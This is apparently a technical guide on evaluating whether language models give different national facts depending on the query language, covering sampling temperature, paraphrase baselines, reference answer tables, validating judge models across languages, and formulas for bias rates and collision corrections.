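Temperature controls how often a model picks a less probable token. At temperature *T*, the model raises each token's original probability *p* to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose a model has only two possible one-token answers, "Japan" with a probability of 70% and "America" with 30%. At a temperature of 0.7 it answers "Japan" about 77% of the time, and at 0.1 more than 99.9% of the time.

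Kim and Kim's settings therefore show which answer the model favours, but not how strongly. A model that slightly favours Japan produces almost the same result as one that is certain. But the test is cheap and easy to repeat because 280 responses cover all the questions in all four languages. The short length limit also makes answers easy to judge, though it can cut off long ones.

Guey and colleagues' five responses per prompt can show that a model's answers vary, but their design required 6,900 responses from each model. Longer answers also tend to mention several claimants, so matching them takes more work. Five responses to one prompt provide less evidence than responses to five different questions, and would be almost identical at a temperature of zero. Levy Yeyati and colleagues chose a temperature above zero because counting identical repeats as separate observations would exaggerate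 the amount of evidence.

Reasoning models write out a long deliberation before they answer, which can use up even a generous output limit. Guey and colleagues at first got complete answers only about 23% of the time from GLM-5.1 and about 80% from MiniMax-M2.7. They switched off the deliberation for both models, raised the limit for MiniMax and collected the answers again, and the rates rose to about 95% and 99%. However, the results now describe the models without their reasoning, which may not be how people use them. A small trial in every language would reveal the problem before the full run.

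For each fact, Manev collected ten answers at a temperature of 0.8 and ten at 1.2, and varied the wording of the prompt at random, so no single phrasing determines the result. The evaluator needs to record which wording produced which answer. Otherwise, they can't distinguish the effect of the wording from chance.

### Rewording a question to get a baseline

A model's answer can change when the question is reworded in the same language. If evaluators compare only an English question with its Japanese translation, they may mistake this sensitivity to wording for an effect of Japanese. They can measure how much the answers change from wording alone by also rewording the question in English.

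An early study, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), measured consistency across paraphrases and across translations into Chinese, German and Japanese. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, compared the two kinds of consistency question by question, though they studied models' written reasoning rather than national facts. For 337 questions, they scored from 0 to 1 how similar the reasoning steps for the original English version were to those for an English paraphrase and for translations into six languages. For 272 of the questions, the reasoning for the original was more similar to that for the paraphrase than to that for the translations, on average. The mean difference was 0.09.

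Many pairs of responses looked very similar as a whole but contained rather different steps. The baseline showed that this also happened between two English responses, so it was not specific to changing language. However, the researchers did not send the identical English question twice, so they can't say how much of the variation between paraphrases was due to chance.

A second translation can't replace rewording because it checks something different. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), a study of how well models predict text, explains that paraphrases show variation within a language, while alternative translations test whether a comparison between languages holds up. Levy Yeyati and colleagues used both. They had the translation program DeepL produce new Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass, and 55 of the 62 Spanish statements differed from the official ones. Even so, 12 of the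 13 robust differences between languages kept their direction and remained robust.

An effect can appear in two independent translations and still depend on how the original statements were phrased. On the economic scale, GPT-3.5 scored 2.1 points further to the right in Spanish than in English with the official translation, and 2.7 points with DeepL's. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues reworded the statements, the difference shrank to -0.03.

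For national facts, the evaluator can count the questions on which the model answers for a different country. Suppose that, out of 50 questions, repeating the same English wording changes the country on two, rewording the English changes it on five, and translating into Japanese changes it on 20. Only about 15 of those 20 changes are then beyond what rewording alone would produce. This estimate is rough because answers may be less stable in Japanese than in English, which the evaluator can check by rewording the Japanese questions too.

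Neither Kim and Kim nor Guey and colleagues reworded their questions in this way, so wording affects their results by an unknown amount. Reworded questions need the same checks as the translations, because a new wording can change which answers are correct. In the United States, 911 answers both the question about the emergency number and "What number do I call for an ambulance?" In Japan, the number is 119 for an ambulance and 110 for the police, so the second question rules out an answer that the first allows.

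## Compiling reference answers and matching responses to them

Every bias rate depends on a reference table with a row for each question and a column for each country. If the table has the wrong dialling code for Japan, a model that correctly answers "+81" in Japanese will count as a mismatch. The table also needs each answer in every query language, so with 70 questions, four countries and four languages, Kim and Kim needed 1,120 entries.

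### Where the answers come from

Kim and Kim took their answers from Wikipedia, which covers most basic national facts, so one person can fill a table quickly. But articles change, and editions in different languages sometimes disagree, so the evaluator should note the edition and the date. Most language models have also learned from Wikipedia. If an article is wrong, a model that repeats the error will score better on that question than one that answers correctly.

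Kim and Kim compiled the table in Korean and then translated it. This is harmless for a dialling code, but it can turn an official text into a paraphrase. Article 1 of Japan's constitution would have gone from Japanese into Korean and back, which may have changed its wording unless the manual check restored it. It is safer to copy each country's answer from a source in that country's language and translate from there.

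For LocQA, the bilingual annotators who translated and checked the questions also researched the answers online. People who read the language can use local sources and notice when a question has several answers. But the method is laborious. LocQA needed 2,156 answers and Mor-Lan and colleagues had only 16 annotators, so most answers must have come from someone researching a country other than their own.

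Official statistics are a third option. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) tested how accurately models recall 11 World Bank statistics, such as population and unemployment, for about 200 countries. The World Bank defines each statistic the same way for every country and updates it yearly. However, some values are missing, and the United Nations may publish a different figure for the same statistic.

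Moayeri and colleagues averaged data from the last three years so that they could keep countries with gaps in their data. Using a single year changed the reference value by 5.6% on average, ranging from 0.6% for the share of land used for farming to 10.3% for women's share of seats in parliament. This was tolerable because they measured how far each answer was from the reference. A three-year average is a poor reference answer in a bias test, because a model that has learned the published figure for 2021 won't match it exactly.

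Correct figures change from year to year, and allowing a margin of error solves this only if the countries' figures are far apart. Unemployment in 2023 was about 2.6% in Japan and 2.7% in South Korea, so a margin wide enough to cover a year's change would accept either figure for both countries. Their populations differ by more than a factor of two, so those figures would still be easy to tell apart.

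### What to record for each answer

Each answer needs a date, partly because models are often out of date. In late 2023, when 2022 figures were already available, 13 of the 20 models that Moayeri and colleagues tested came closest to the 2021 figures. If an answer has changed recently, the table should also include the old one, marked as old, because a model that names Japan's previous prime minister in Japanese is out of date, but its answer is still about Japan.

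The table also needs to list the different ways of writing each answer. Kim and Kim's Japanese entry for Japan is the formal name, 日本国, although most people would write 日本. Their Chinese entry for China is the everyday name, 中国. Exact matching would therefore reject the everyday name in Japanese but accept it in Chinese. A Japanese response may also give the year of the constitution in the Japanese calendar, as Shōwa 21 instead of 1946.

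Some questions have several valid answers in one country. Mor-Lan and colleagues told their annotators to list these as separate short entries, such as "18", "19" and "21", and not to combine them in a sentence. The evaluator also has to decide whether one entry is enough, such as "German" for the national languages of Switzerland, which has four, and whether to accept a less precise answer, such as "1948" where the table has "17 July 1948". *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a study of how to grade short answers, warns that comparison with references can miss correct answers that are less specific or only cover part of the question.

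An empty cell is ambiguous, so the table should distinguish "no answer exists" from "not found". If a country has never had a president, a response that points this out can match the reference answer. If the evaluator couldn't find the answer, the question should not count for that country.

Here is a complete row for the question "What is the minimum age for buying alcohol?"

| | South Korea | China | Japan | United States |
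|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 19 | 18 | 20 | 21 |
| Other accepted forms | 만 19세; "from 1 January of the year you turn 19" | 18周岁; 十八岁 | 二十歳; はたち | twenty-one |
| Source | Youth Protection Act | Law on the Protection of Minors | Act prohibiting drinking under the age of 20 | State laws |
| Correct on | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| Notes | Accept "20" only if the response refers to traditional Korean age | No minimum age for drinking itself | Adulthood begins at 18, but the age for alcohol is still 20 | Some territories, such as Puerto Rico, allow 18 |

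The Korean note prevents a Korean response of "20" from matching Japan when the response uses traditional Korean ages. In that system, a baby is one year old at birth and everyone gains a year on 1 January. South Koreans can buy alcohol from the start of the year in which they turn 19, when they are 20 in the traditional system.

### When national sources disagree

Official sources can disagree because they measure different things. For years China gave the height of Mount Everest as 8,844 metres, measured to the rock, while Nepal gave 8,848, which included the snow. The two countries announced a joint figure of 8,848.86 metres in 2020. In such cases, the table can list both figures as correct.

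Other disagreements are political. Japan's official area of about 378,000 square kilometres includes roughly 5,000 square kilometres of islands that Russia controls. The Japanese column should list Japan's own figure, because a match is meant to show that the model gave Japan's answer. If the table also has a column for Russia, the question belongs with the disputed facts.

Guey and colleagues had to assess many conflicting national sources when they counted the honours each country gives its inventors, such as stamps, statues or holidays. They searched in each inventor's national language because English sources often omit such honours. They labelled every source as official, academic, journalistic or weak, and didn't count honours supported only by weak sources, such as blogs or wikis. They confirmed about 190 of 392 possible honours.

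The rule on weak sources affected two honours that Guey and colleagues had expected to find: a Chinese national stamp of the printer Bi Sheng and a circulating Brazilian banknote showing the aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont. Neither exists. No second person repeated the search, but readers can check each confirmed honour because its source is listed. A reference table should also list a source for every confirmed entry.

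### What to tell the judge

For many questions, a short program can replace a judge model by searching each response for a string such as "+81" or "20". It will treat all the languages alike if it first converts Chinese numerals and Japanese calendar years to a standard form. But a program can't easily tell an answer from a passing mention, as in "The age is 20, unlike in the United States, where it is 21."

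*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what models know about the basics of reading and writing, combines the two methods. A program grades the multiple-choice answers, and a judge model grades the short answers and any multiple-choice responses that the program can't read. Each verdict is labeled with the method that produced it. In a bias test, this would show whether a difference between languages appears under only one method.

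Kim and Kim asked GPT-4o whether a response matched a reference answer, allowing only "yes" or "no" as a reply. The instruction doesn't include the question or define a match, so it gives no rule for whether "Korea" matches "Republic of Korea", or whether a response that lists four countries' dialling codes matches a reference answer with only one of them.

Mor-Lan and colleagues gave their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, much more information. It received the question, the response, all the reference answers for that language and the American one, and it returned every answer that the response presented as correct. They instructed the judge to accept translations and other equivalents, leave out answers mentioned only for contrast, and ignore any reasoning before the final answer. In a separate step, the judge marked the local answers that mean the same as the American one, so that the researchers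 could correct for collisions.

The judge in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) had to mark a response as correct if any part of it agreed with the right answer. This rule is reasonable for an ordinary quiz, where each question has only one right answer, but in a bias test it would match a response to the United States even if the response mentioned the American drinking age only for contrast.

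Judge models can also grade by their own knowledge instead of the table. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with different ones and found that judges often failed to follow the new reference. The problem almost disappeared when the replacement matched the judge's own knowledge. A table of national answers could easily cause such conflicts. For "What is the emergency number?", a judge that treats 911 as correct may reject "119", even though it matches the Japanese entry.

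The evaluator can tell the judge to decide only whether two answers mean the same thing, not whether they are true. This may not be enough, because the study attributes judges' failures to references that contradict their knowledge, not to an inability to follow instructions. Leaving out the question, as Kim and Kim did, might help, but it makes short answers harder to interpret.

### How GPT-4o and human raters differed

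Kim and Kim also had people judge the responses, and the results were very different. These are some of the percentages of responses that matched each country's answer:

| Model and query language | Query country, GPT-4o | Query country, humans | Home country, GPT-4o | Home country, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bllossom, Korean | 43 | 87 | 43 | 87 |
| Bllossom, Japanese | 30 | 46 | 23 | 49 |
| Qwen1.5, English | 33 | 56 | 14 | 9 |
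| Rakuten, Korean | 50 | 33 | 23 | 11 |
| GPT-4, Chinese | 31 | 20 | 24 | 19 |

The human raters found more matches with the query country than GPT-4o did in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and language. One likely reason is that Kim and Kim asked the raters to accept culturally or historically valid answers that were missing from the table, which GPT-4o could not do.

Missing answers can't explain the two exceptions, Rakuten in Korean and GPT-4 in Chinese. For Rakuten, the human raters accepted about 12 fewer of the 70 responses than GPT-4o did. The overall rates aren't enough to tell whether GPT-4o accepted responses that didn't match or the raters rejected some that did.

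The rates do limit how often the two methods can have agreed. For Bllossom in Korean, the rates differ by 44 points, so the verdicts must have differed on at least 44% of the responses. Similar rates don't guarantee agreement. For Llama 3 in Korean, GPT-4o's rate was 40% and the human raters' was 43%, but they may have accepted different responses.

The choice of judge also affects the conclusions. For Qwen1.5 in English, the query country leads the home country by 19 points according to GPT-4o and by 47 according to the human raters. For Bllossom in Japanese, GPT-4o matched more responses to Japan, while the human raters matched slightly more to South Korea.

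To make the two methods comparable, an evaluator can add the missing answers to the table and judge every response again. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* found gaps in its answer list because many models kept giving the same unlisted synonym. An evaluator can look for similar repeats among the responses that match no listed answer. The search has to cover every query language, because adding answers only in Korean would raise only the Korean rates.

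Using more judges would not fix an incomplete table of reference answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* points out that judges that rely on the references all mark down the same correct answers missing from the table, so averaging their scores doesn't remove the error. Taking the references away doesn't help either, since judges without them tend to accept too many wrong answers.

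### Measuring agreement

Mor-Lan and colleagues checked 80 of their judge's verdicts by hand and agreed with 92%. The sample was small, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 97%. It also averaged fewer than seven verdicts for each of the 12 languages, too few to detect a problem in any single language. There was some reason to check each language separately, because the judge found no listed answer in 11% of the responses to English questions and 28% of those to Hebrew ones. The models may have given fewer definite answers in Hebrew, or the judge may have missed some.

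They also repeated the whole evaluation with a second judge, GPT-5-mini. Across the tested models, the two judges' scores for bias towards American answers had a correlation of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The choice of judge therefore hardly affects which models look most biased. The scores could still be wrong, because two judges' scores can correlate perfectly even if one judge's are always ten points higher.

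Guey and colleagues compared individual verdicts. Two judge models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, decided which inventors each response named, and they agreed on 98.4% of 190,607 decisions. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.95. The formula is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each judge gave its usual proportion of each verdict at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

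Kappa can be low even when two judges rarely disagree. The same two models agreed on 97% of responses when judging whether a response presented one inventor as settled fact and mentioned no rival, but kappa was only 0.60 because such responses are rare. If each judge picked 4% of the responses at random, they would still agree about 92% of the time (0.96² + 0.04²). Kappa measures how far agreement rises from this chance level towards 100%, and 97% is only about 60% of the way.

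For the same reason, comparing kappa between languages can be misleading. On that question, the judges agreed on 96.9% of the English responses and 96.0% of the Hindi ones, yet kappa was 0.42 in English and 0.72 in Hindi, where such responses were more common. From kappa alone, an evaluator would conclude that the judges were much worse in English. It is clearer to report separately how many matches the judge missed and how many it accepted wrongly.

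Guey and colleagues also tested both of these judge models. Since models tend to favour their own writing, the researchers never used a model's verdict on its own responses. The rule doesn't cover models from the same developer, so GPT-4o mini still judged GPT-5.3's responses. Mor-Lan and colleagues had no such rule, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged its own responses as well as those of the other models.

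Two judge models may also make the same mistakes, so their agreement can't replace human checks. Guey and colleagues acknowledge this and call human validation the most important next step. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* provides an example of such validation. Two of its authors rated 235 responses using the same criteria as the judge model, which agreed with one of them 90.2% of the time (kappa 0.81) and with the other 86.0% of the time (kappa 0.73). Because the raters and the judge applied the same criteria, these figures reflect the judge's reliability, which Kim and Kim's comparison can't isolate.

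### Judges are less reliable in some languages

A judge that works well in English may not work well in other languages. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven judge models, including GPT-5.1, the same questions in 15 languages, each with one right and one wrong answer. The judges chose the right answer most often in European languages, less often in Asian languages and least often in Swahili and Yoruba. The gap between languages was wider for subjects such as psychology and economics than for mathematics and engineering. When one answer was in English and the other was not, most judges favoured the English one.

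These judges had no reference answer, so they had to know the facts themselves. Matching a response to a table is easier, and the gaps between languages are probably smaller. But a judge that misses more matches in Japanese than in English still skews a bias test, because it makes the model look less influenced by Japanese.

Researchers often don't check for this. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used judge models in multilingual settings or for languages with little training data. Eight had no comparison with human verdicts or known answers, and some of the others made the comparison only in English. In one of these studies, Fu and Liu had judges assess the same content in 25 languages. Agreement between the languages was only about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of verdicts. The judges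 were older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

The review also found that the best judge can depend on the language. In one study, a GPT-4o model was the most accurate judge in English, but a Qwen model was slightly better in the other European languages. Another study found that a small judge model did better with reference answers than without them, and better with references in English than in the language of the response. If a judge performs poorly in one language, giving it the reference in English as well may help.

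Different scripts can cause a similar problem. Guey and colleagues considered whether their judges might recognise Попов in a Russian response more easily than a transliteration of the name in another language, which would exaggerate the effect of asking in Russian. They repeated the analysis with only the inventors whose assigned language uses the Latin alphabet. Asking in an inventor's language still raised the odds of a mention by 49%, compared with 80% for all inventors. Script recognition can't explain the whole effect, though it might explain part of the difference between the two figures.

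### Validating a judge in each language

An evaluator can check a judge model in the following way, repeating steps 2 to 5 for every query language.

1. Write down what counts as a match, and give the same rules and reference table to the judge and the human raters.
2. Make about 20 test pairs with known verdicts. Include different spellings, answers mentioned only for contrast, and pairs in which the response and the reference agree on something false. If the judge rejects the false pairs, it is relying on its own knowledge.
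3. Draw a random sample of 50 responses that the judge accepted and 50 that it rejected. A sample of all responses might contain very few of one kind.
4. Have two fluent speakers rate the sample independently, without seeing the judge's verdicts or the names of the models. Record how often they agree before they settle their differences.
5. Count the accepted responses that the raters reject and the rejected ones that they accept.
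6. Add any missing answers to the table in all languages, run the judge again on every response, and check a new sample.
7. Repeat the check when the judge model changes or a new model joins the test. Moayeri and colleagues give similar advice for the program that extracted numbers from their responses, because each model can have its own odd ways of answering.

The counts from step 5 can also correct the match rate. Suppose the judge accepts 40% of the responses in Japanese and 47% in English. The raters agree with 48 of the 50 accepted Japanese responses but find 6 matches among the 50 rejected ones. The corrected Japanese rate is

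0.40 × 48/50 + 0.60 × 6/50 = 0.456, or about 46%.

If the raters agree with 49 of the 50 accepted English responses and find one match among those rejected, the corrected English rate is about 47%, and most of the seven-point difference between the languages came from the judge's errors.

The correction is approximate. With 6 matches among 50 rejected responses, the true share of matches could plausibly be from 6% to 24%. If the correction is as large as the difference the evaluator wants to report, it is better to have people judge every response in that language. In a study the size of Kim and Kim's, with 70 questions and five models, they would judge 350 short answers per language.

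## Calculating the bias rates

Once every response has a verdict, the evaluator can calculate the two bias rates. Kim and Kim define them as follows:

MBR = responses that match the home country's answer / all responses

IBR = responses that match the query country's answer / all responses

When Qwen1.5 answered the 70 questions in Japanese, for example, the human raters matched 8 responses to China and 33 to Japan. Its model bias rate was therefore 8/70, or 11%, and its inference bias rate was 33/70, or 47%. Five responses matched both countries' answers and count toward both rates, so neither rate measures how often the model's response matched only one country's answer.

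### When the rates can't tell the countries apart

When the home country and the query country are the same, the two rates count the same answers. Bllossom gave South Korea's answer to 61 of the 70 questions in Korean, so both of its rates are 87%. That figure doesn't distinguish the effect of its Korean training from the effect of asking in Korean.

The two rates partly overlap because of collisions, where two countries have the same answer to a question. South Korea and Japan are in the same time zone, for instance, so a Korean model that answers "UTC+9" in Japanese raises both rates.

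Kim and Kim write that they label a response neutral if it matches both countries or neither, and that they exclude neutral responses from the main rates. Their tables don't follow this rule. They note under the human verdicts that the two rates can add up to more than 100% because one response can satisfy both criteria. If they had applied the rule, Bllossom's rates in Korean would both be zero, since in Korean its every match with the home country is also a match with the query country.

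### Recovering the four-way counts

The evaluator can avoid this confusion by sorting every response into one of four groups: it matches only the home country (*H*), only the query country (*Q*), both (*B*) or neither (*N*). The two rates are then

MBR = (*H* + *B*) / (*H* + *Q* + *B* + *N*)

IBR = (*Q* + *B*) / (*H* + *Q* + *B* + *N*)

The rates alone don't determine the four counts. For Bllossom in Japanese, the published rates of 49% and 46% correspond to 34 matches with South Korea and 32 with Japan. The number of responses that match only one country could range from 2, if 32 responses matched both, to 66, if none did.

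Kim and Kim's appendix contains the missing information. For each topic, it lists the two rates along with the percentage of responses that matched both countries and the percentage that matched neither. The counts for Bllossom's politics questions in Japanese can be calculated from these figures in three steps.

1. Multiply each percentage by the 18 questions in the topic. The model bias rate of 61.1% is 11 responses, the inference bias rate of 72.2% is 13, the 44.4% that matched both are 8, and the 11.1% that matched neither are 2.
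2. Subtract the overlap. South Korea alone has 11 − 8 = 3 responses, and Japan alone has 13 − 8 = 5.
3. Check the total: 3 + 5 + 8 + 2 = 18.

Repeating this for every topic gives the full table for Bllossom in Japanese.

| Topic | South Korea only | Japan only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overview | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Geography | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Politics | 3 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Military | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
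| Economics | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Society | 8 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Other | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 20 | 12 | 16 |

The totals give the published rates, since (22 + 12)/70 is 49% and (20 + 12)/70 is 46%. This confirms that Kim and Kim counted responses matching both countries towards both rates.

For Llama 3 in Chinese, the same steps give 7 responses that match only the United States, 33 that match only China, 4 that match both and 26 that match neither. The bias rate depends on whether "excluding" the neutral responses means removing them from only the numerator or from the denominator as well.

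| Calculation | Bllossom in Japanese: home, query | Llama 3 in Chinese: home, query |
|---|---|---|
| As published, overlap counted in both rates | 48.6%, 45.7% | 15.7%, 52.9% |
| One-country matches, divided by all 70 responses | 31.4%, 28.6% | 10.0%, 47.1% |
| One-country matches, divided by all one-country matches | 52.4%, 47.6% | 17.5%, 82.5% |

Bllossom's model bias and inference bias are nearly equal on every calculation. Kim and Kim single it out as the one case where model bias exceeded inference bias, but the difference is two responses, 22 to 20. Economics and society account for 17 of the 22 model-bias responses.

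The calculation matters more for Llama 3. Its published inference bias rate is about 3.4 times its model bias rate, but responses that match only China outnumber those that match only the United States by 4.7 to one. The published ratio is lower because responses that match both countries count toward both rates, which raises the smaller rate proportionally more. The gap between the rates stays at 37 percentage points either way, so someone who has only the published rates can trust the gap more than the ratio.

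Rakuten in Korean is an extreme case. All eight of its responses that matched Japan also matched South Korea, so none was a distinctly Japanese answer, even though its published model bias rate of 11% suggests a weak pull towards Japan.

The second calculation divides by all responses and shows how often the model visibly answered for each country. The third divides by the one-country matches and shows which country the model favoured when the response could reveal a preference, but it may be based on few responses. For Rakuten in Korean, the third calculation would give 100% for South Korea, based on 15 of the 70 responses.

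A response can match both countries because of a collision or because the model lists both answers. For example, a model that lists the dialling codes of South Korea and Japan matches both, even though the codes differ. Kim and Kim asked for a direct answer, which probably made such lists rare, but they are common when a model receives only the question. The evaluator can separate the two cases by marking the collisions in the reference table before the test.

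### Correcting for collisions

The four-way table works for two countries and one match at a time. Mor-Lan and colleagues had a different problem. They wanted to know how often 32 models gave American answers in 11 languages other than English, some of them spoken in many countries. Their formula subtracts the matches that would occur even without an American default:

*B*(US) = *P*(observed) − *P*(expected)

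For a given language, the observed frequency is the share of questions for which the response includes the American answer. The expected frequency is how often a model would give the American answer if it never defaulted to the United States and instead answered each question for a randomly chosen country where the language is spoken. It equals the share of those countries with the same answer as the United States, averaged over all the questions.

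Here are three questions in Indonesian, with Indonesia as the only country to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Question | American answer | Indonesian answer | Response | Observed | Expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal drinking age | 21 | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Emergency number | 911 | 112 | 911 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Currency | US dollar | Rupiah | Rupiah | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A simple count would give two American answers out of three, or 67%. The corrected score is 2/3 − 1/3, or 0.33, because the drinking-age question no longer contributes. LocQA assigns both Indonesia and Malaysia to the Indonesian language. With two countries, the expected value for a question is 1 if both share the American answer, 0.5 if one does, and 0 if neither does.

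Mor-Lan and colleagues calculate the score separately for each language and then average the 11 results, so that Spanish, with its 20 countries, doesn't dominate. Across all the models, the observed frequency was 50% and the expected frequency was 26%, for an average score of 0.24.

The correction applies to the whole set, not to single responses. If the model in the example also avoided a question about the weekend, which is Saturday and Sunday in both countries, the observed and expected frequencies would both be 2/4 and the score would fall to zero, even though the model gave 911 as Indonesia's emergency number.

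The score also has a ceiling that depends on the questions. If 54% of the expected answers are American anyway, it can't exceed 0.46. This makes topics hard to compare, but a small extension of the formula helps. Suppose a model gives the American answer by default on a share *d* of the questions and otherwise behaves like the imaginary unbiased model. Then

*P*(observed) = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *P*(expected)

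and solving for *d* gives

*d* = (*P*(observed) − *P*(expected)) / (1 − *P*(expected))

This has the same form as Cohen's kappa. Applied to the topic averages of Mor-Lan and colleagues, it changes the order.

| Topic | Observed | Expected | Difference | Rescaled (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and country | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Language | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Holidays and calendar | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
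| Leisure and culture | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Law | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Questions about the state and country have the highest score on the original measure but only the third highest after rescaling. They have few collisions, so American answers have more chances to show up. The rescaled figures depend on the assumption that a model either defaults to the United States or gives one local answer. Many models list several answers, so *d* is a rough guide.

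Lists affect the original score too. A response that lists several countries' dialling codes, including the American one, raises the score as much as one that gives only the American code. Mor-Lan and colleagues therefore also sort the American answers by whether they replace the local answer or appear beside it. Anyone who reports the score needs this breakdown, because users would experience the two cases very differently.

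The same correction works for any home country. The evaluator subtracts the share of questions on which the home country and the query country have the same answer from the model bias rate. If South Korea and Japan share 12 answers in Kim and Kim's set, Bllossom's corrected rate in Japanese is 34/70 − 12/70, or 31%, the same as the share of responses that match only South Korea. If they share 16 answers and Bllossom answered four of those questions incorrectly, the corrected rate is 26%. The published tables don't include the number of shared answers, but an evaluator could count them in the public dataset.

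### Countries that share a language

An American default is only one way to favour a country. A model may also favour Germany over Austria and Switzerland when it answers in German. Mor-Lan and colleagues measure this with a ratio for each country:

*B*(country) = observed share of matches / expected share of matches

A country's observed share is the number of questions on which the response matches that country, divided by the total matches for all countries that share the language. A bias rate above 1 means the country appears more often than expected, and a rate below 1 means it appears less often.

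The expected share again comes from a model that picks a country at random. Germany and Austria both use the euro, so on a question about currency, this model matches Germany whenever it picks either one. For each question, a country therefore receives one point for every country that shares its answer, including itself. Its expected share is its points divided by the total points of all countries.

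Suppose the test has two questions, one about the currency and one about the dialling code, and the model answers "euro" and "+49".

| | Germany | Austria | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | Euro | Euro | Swiss franc |
| Dialling code | +49 | +43 | +41 |
| Expected points | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Expected share | 3/8 | 3/8 | 2/8 |
| Matches | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Observed share | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
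| Ratio | 1.78 | 0.89 | 0 |

To get one figure per model, Mor-Lan and colleagues take each ratio's distance from 1, average the distances within each language, and then average those scores across languages. For German, the distances are 0.78, 0.11 and 1, so the score is 0.63. They exclude languages with only one country, because the ratio would always be 1.

A response that lists every country's answer doesn't score zero, even though it seems fair. In the example, it would match each country twice, giving ratios of 0.89 for Germany and Austria and 1.33 for Switzerland. This is because the formula's neutral point is a random choice of country, and compared with that, a complete list favours countries whose answers are unusual. The formula also treats all countries equally whatever their size, so a model that answered for each country in proportion to its number of German speakers would count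 as biased towards Germany.

### Comparing one answer across languages

The measures so far compare countries within a language. A measure can also compare one country's answer across languages, which suits questions with a single recorded answer or a fixed list of claimants.

For BorderLines, Li and colleagues follow the country that controls a disputed territory. They calculate how often a model names this country when asked in its own language (*C*) and how often, on average, when asked in the other claimants' languages (*O*). The bias score is the relative difference:

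ΔCS = (*C* − *O*) / *O*

"CS" stands for concurrence score, the share of responses that agree with the recorded controller. The researchers use this term instead of "accuracy" because the territories are disputed. GPT-4 named the controller 76.9% of the time in the controller's language and 63.2% in the other languages, a relative difference of about 22%. This difference is zero for a model that gives the same answer in every language, and averages zero for a model that guesses.

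The score grows quickly when *O* is small. The 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, scored 71.6% and 36.9%, while BLOOMZ, the same model after training to follow instructions, scored 67.1% and 48.9%. BLOOM's gap is almost twice as large in percentage points (35 against 18), but its relative difference is about two and a half times as large (94% against 37%). If a model never names the controller in the other languages, the formula divides by zero. For one territory with two claimants, *O* can only be 0% or 100%, so the score makes sense only for averages over many territories.

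This measure also needs a recorded controller, which 90 of the 251 territories lack. For those 90, Li and colleagues calculate consistency, the share of response pairs that agree. If a model assigns a territory to Spain in Spanish and English but to Morocco in Arabic, one of the three pairs agrees and the consistency is 33%. Random guessing would reach 43.5% on their data. Consistency measures how much the answers vary between languages, but not whether they favor the country whose language is used.

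Guey and colleagues use a difference in percentage points, which they call the in-language advantage. It is the share of responses in an inventor's assigned language that name the inventor, minus the share in the other eleven languages combined. The same rates can be used to calculate a relative increase, as in BorderLines, or an odds ratio. The odds of a mention are the share of responses with the name divided by the share without it.

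| Inventor | Assigned language | Other languages | Difference | Relative increase | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popov (radio) | 85% | 48% | 37 points | 77% | About 6 |
| Bi Sheng (printing) | 98% | 79% | 19 points | 24% | About 13 |
| Meucci (telephone) | 89% | 83% | 6 points | 7% | About 1.7 |
| Newton (calculus) | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 0% | Undefined |

Popov's language effect is larger than Bi Sheng's in percentage points but smaller in odds. Models already named Bi Sheng 79% of the time in other languages, so he could gain at most 21 points, and he gained nearly all of them. Newton could not gain any, so his question can't detect an effect of English on models, and his zero doesn't rule one out.

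Percentage points are the easiest measure to understand. Popov's difference of 37 points means that 37 more responses in every hundred mention him. Odds ratios are better for combining results for inventors with very different starting rates, and Guey and colleagues use them for their overall estimate of 1.80. That ratio would raise a rate of 50% to 64%, and a rate of 90% only to 94%, though readers easily mistake it for an 80% increase in mentions.

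Comparing languages also helps separate the effect of the language from that of the model in cells where the home country and the query country are the same. Bllossom gave South Korea's answer to 87% of the questions in Korean and to 29% on average in Japanese, Chinese and English. The model is the same, so the gap of about 59 points reflects the language of the question. The other three small models gave South Korea's answer to 38% of the questions in Korean on average, 49 points less than Bllossom. That gap reflects the model, though it may come from better knowledge of South Korea rather than a leaning towards it.

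When a model receives the same documents with both language versions of a question, a difference in percentage points can isolate its choice between sources. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, took facts from Wikipedia articles in five languages, including Korean. They gave models the original article together with an English one that either lacked the fact or contradicted it. They asked the same question in both languages, with the same two articles each time, and subtracted the percentage of English responses that matched the original fact from the percentage of matching responses in the other language.

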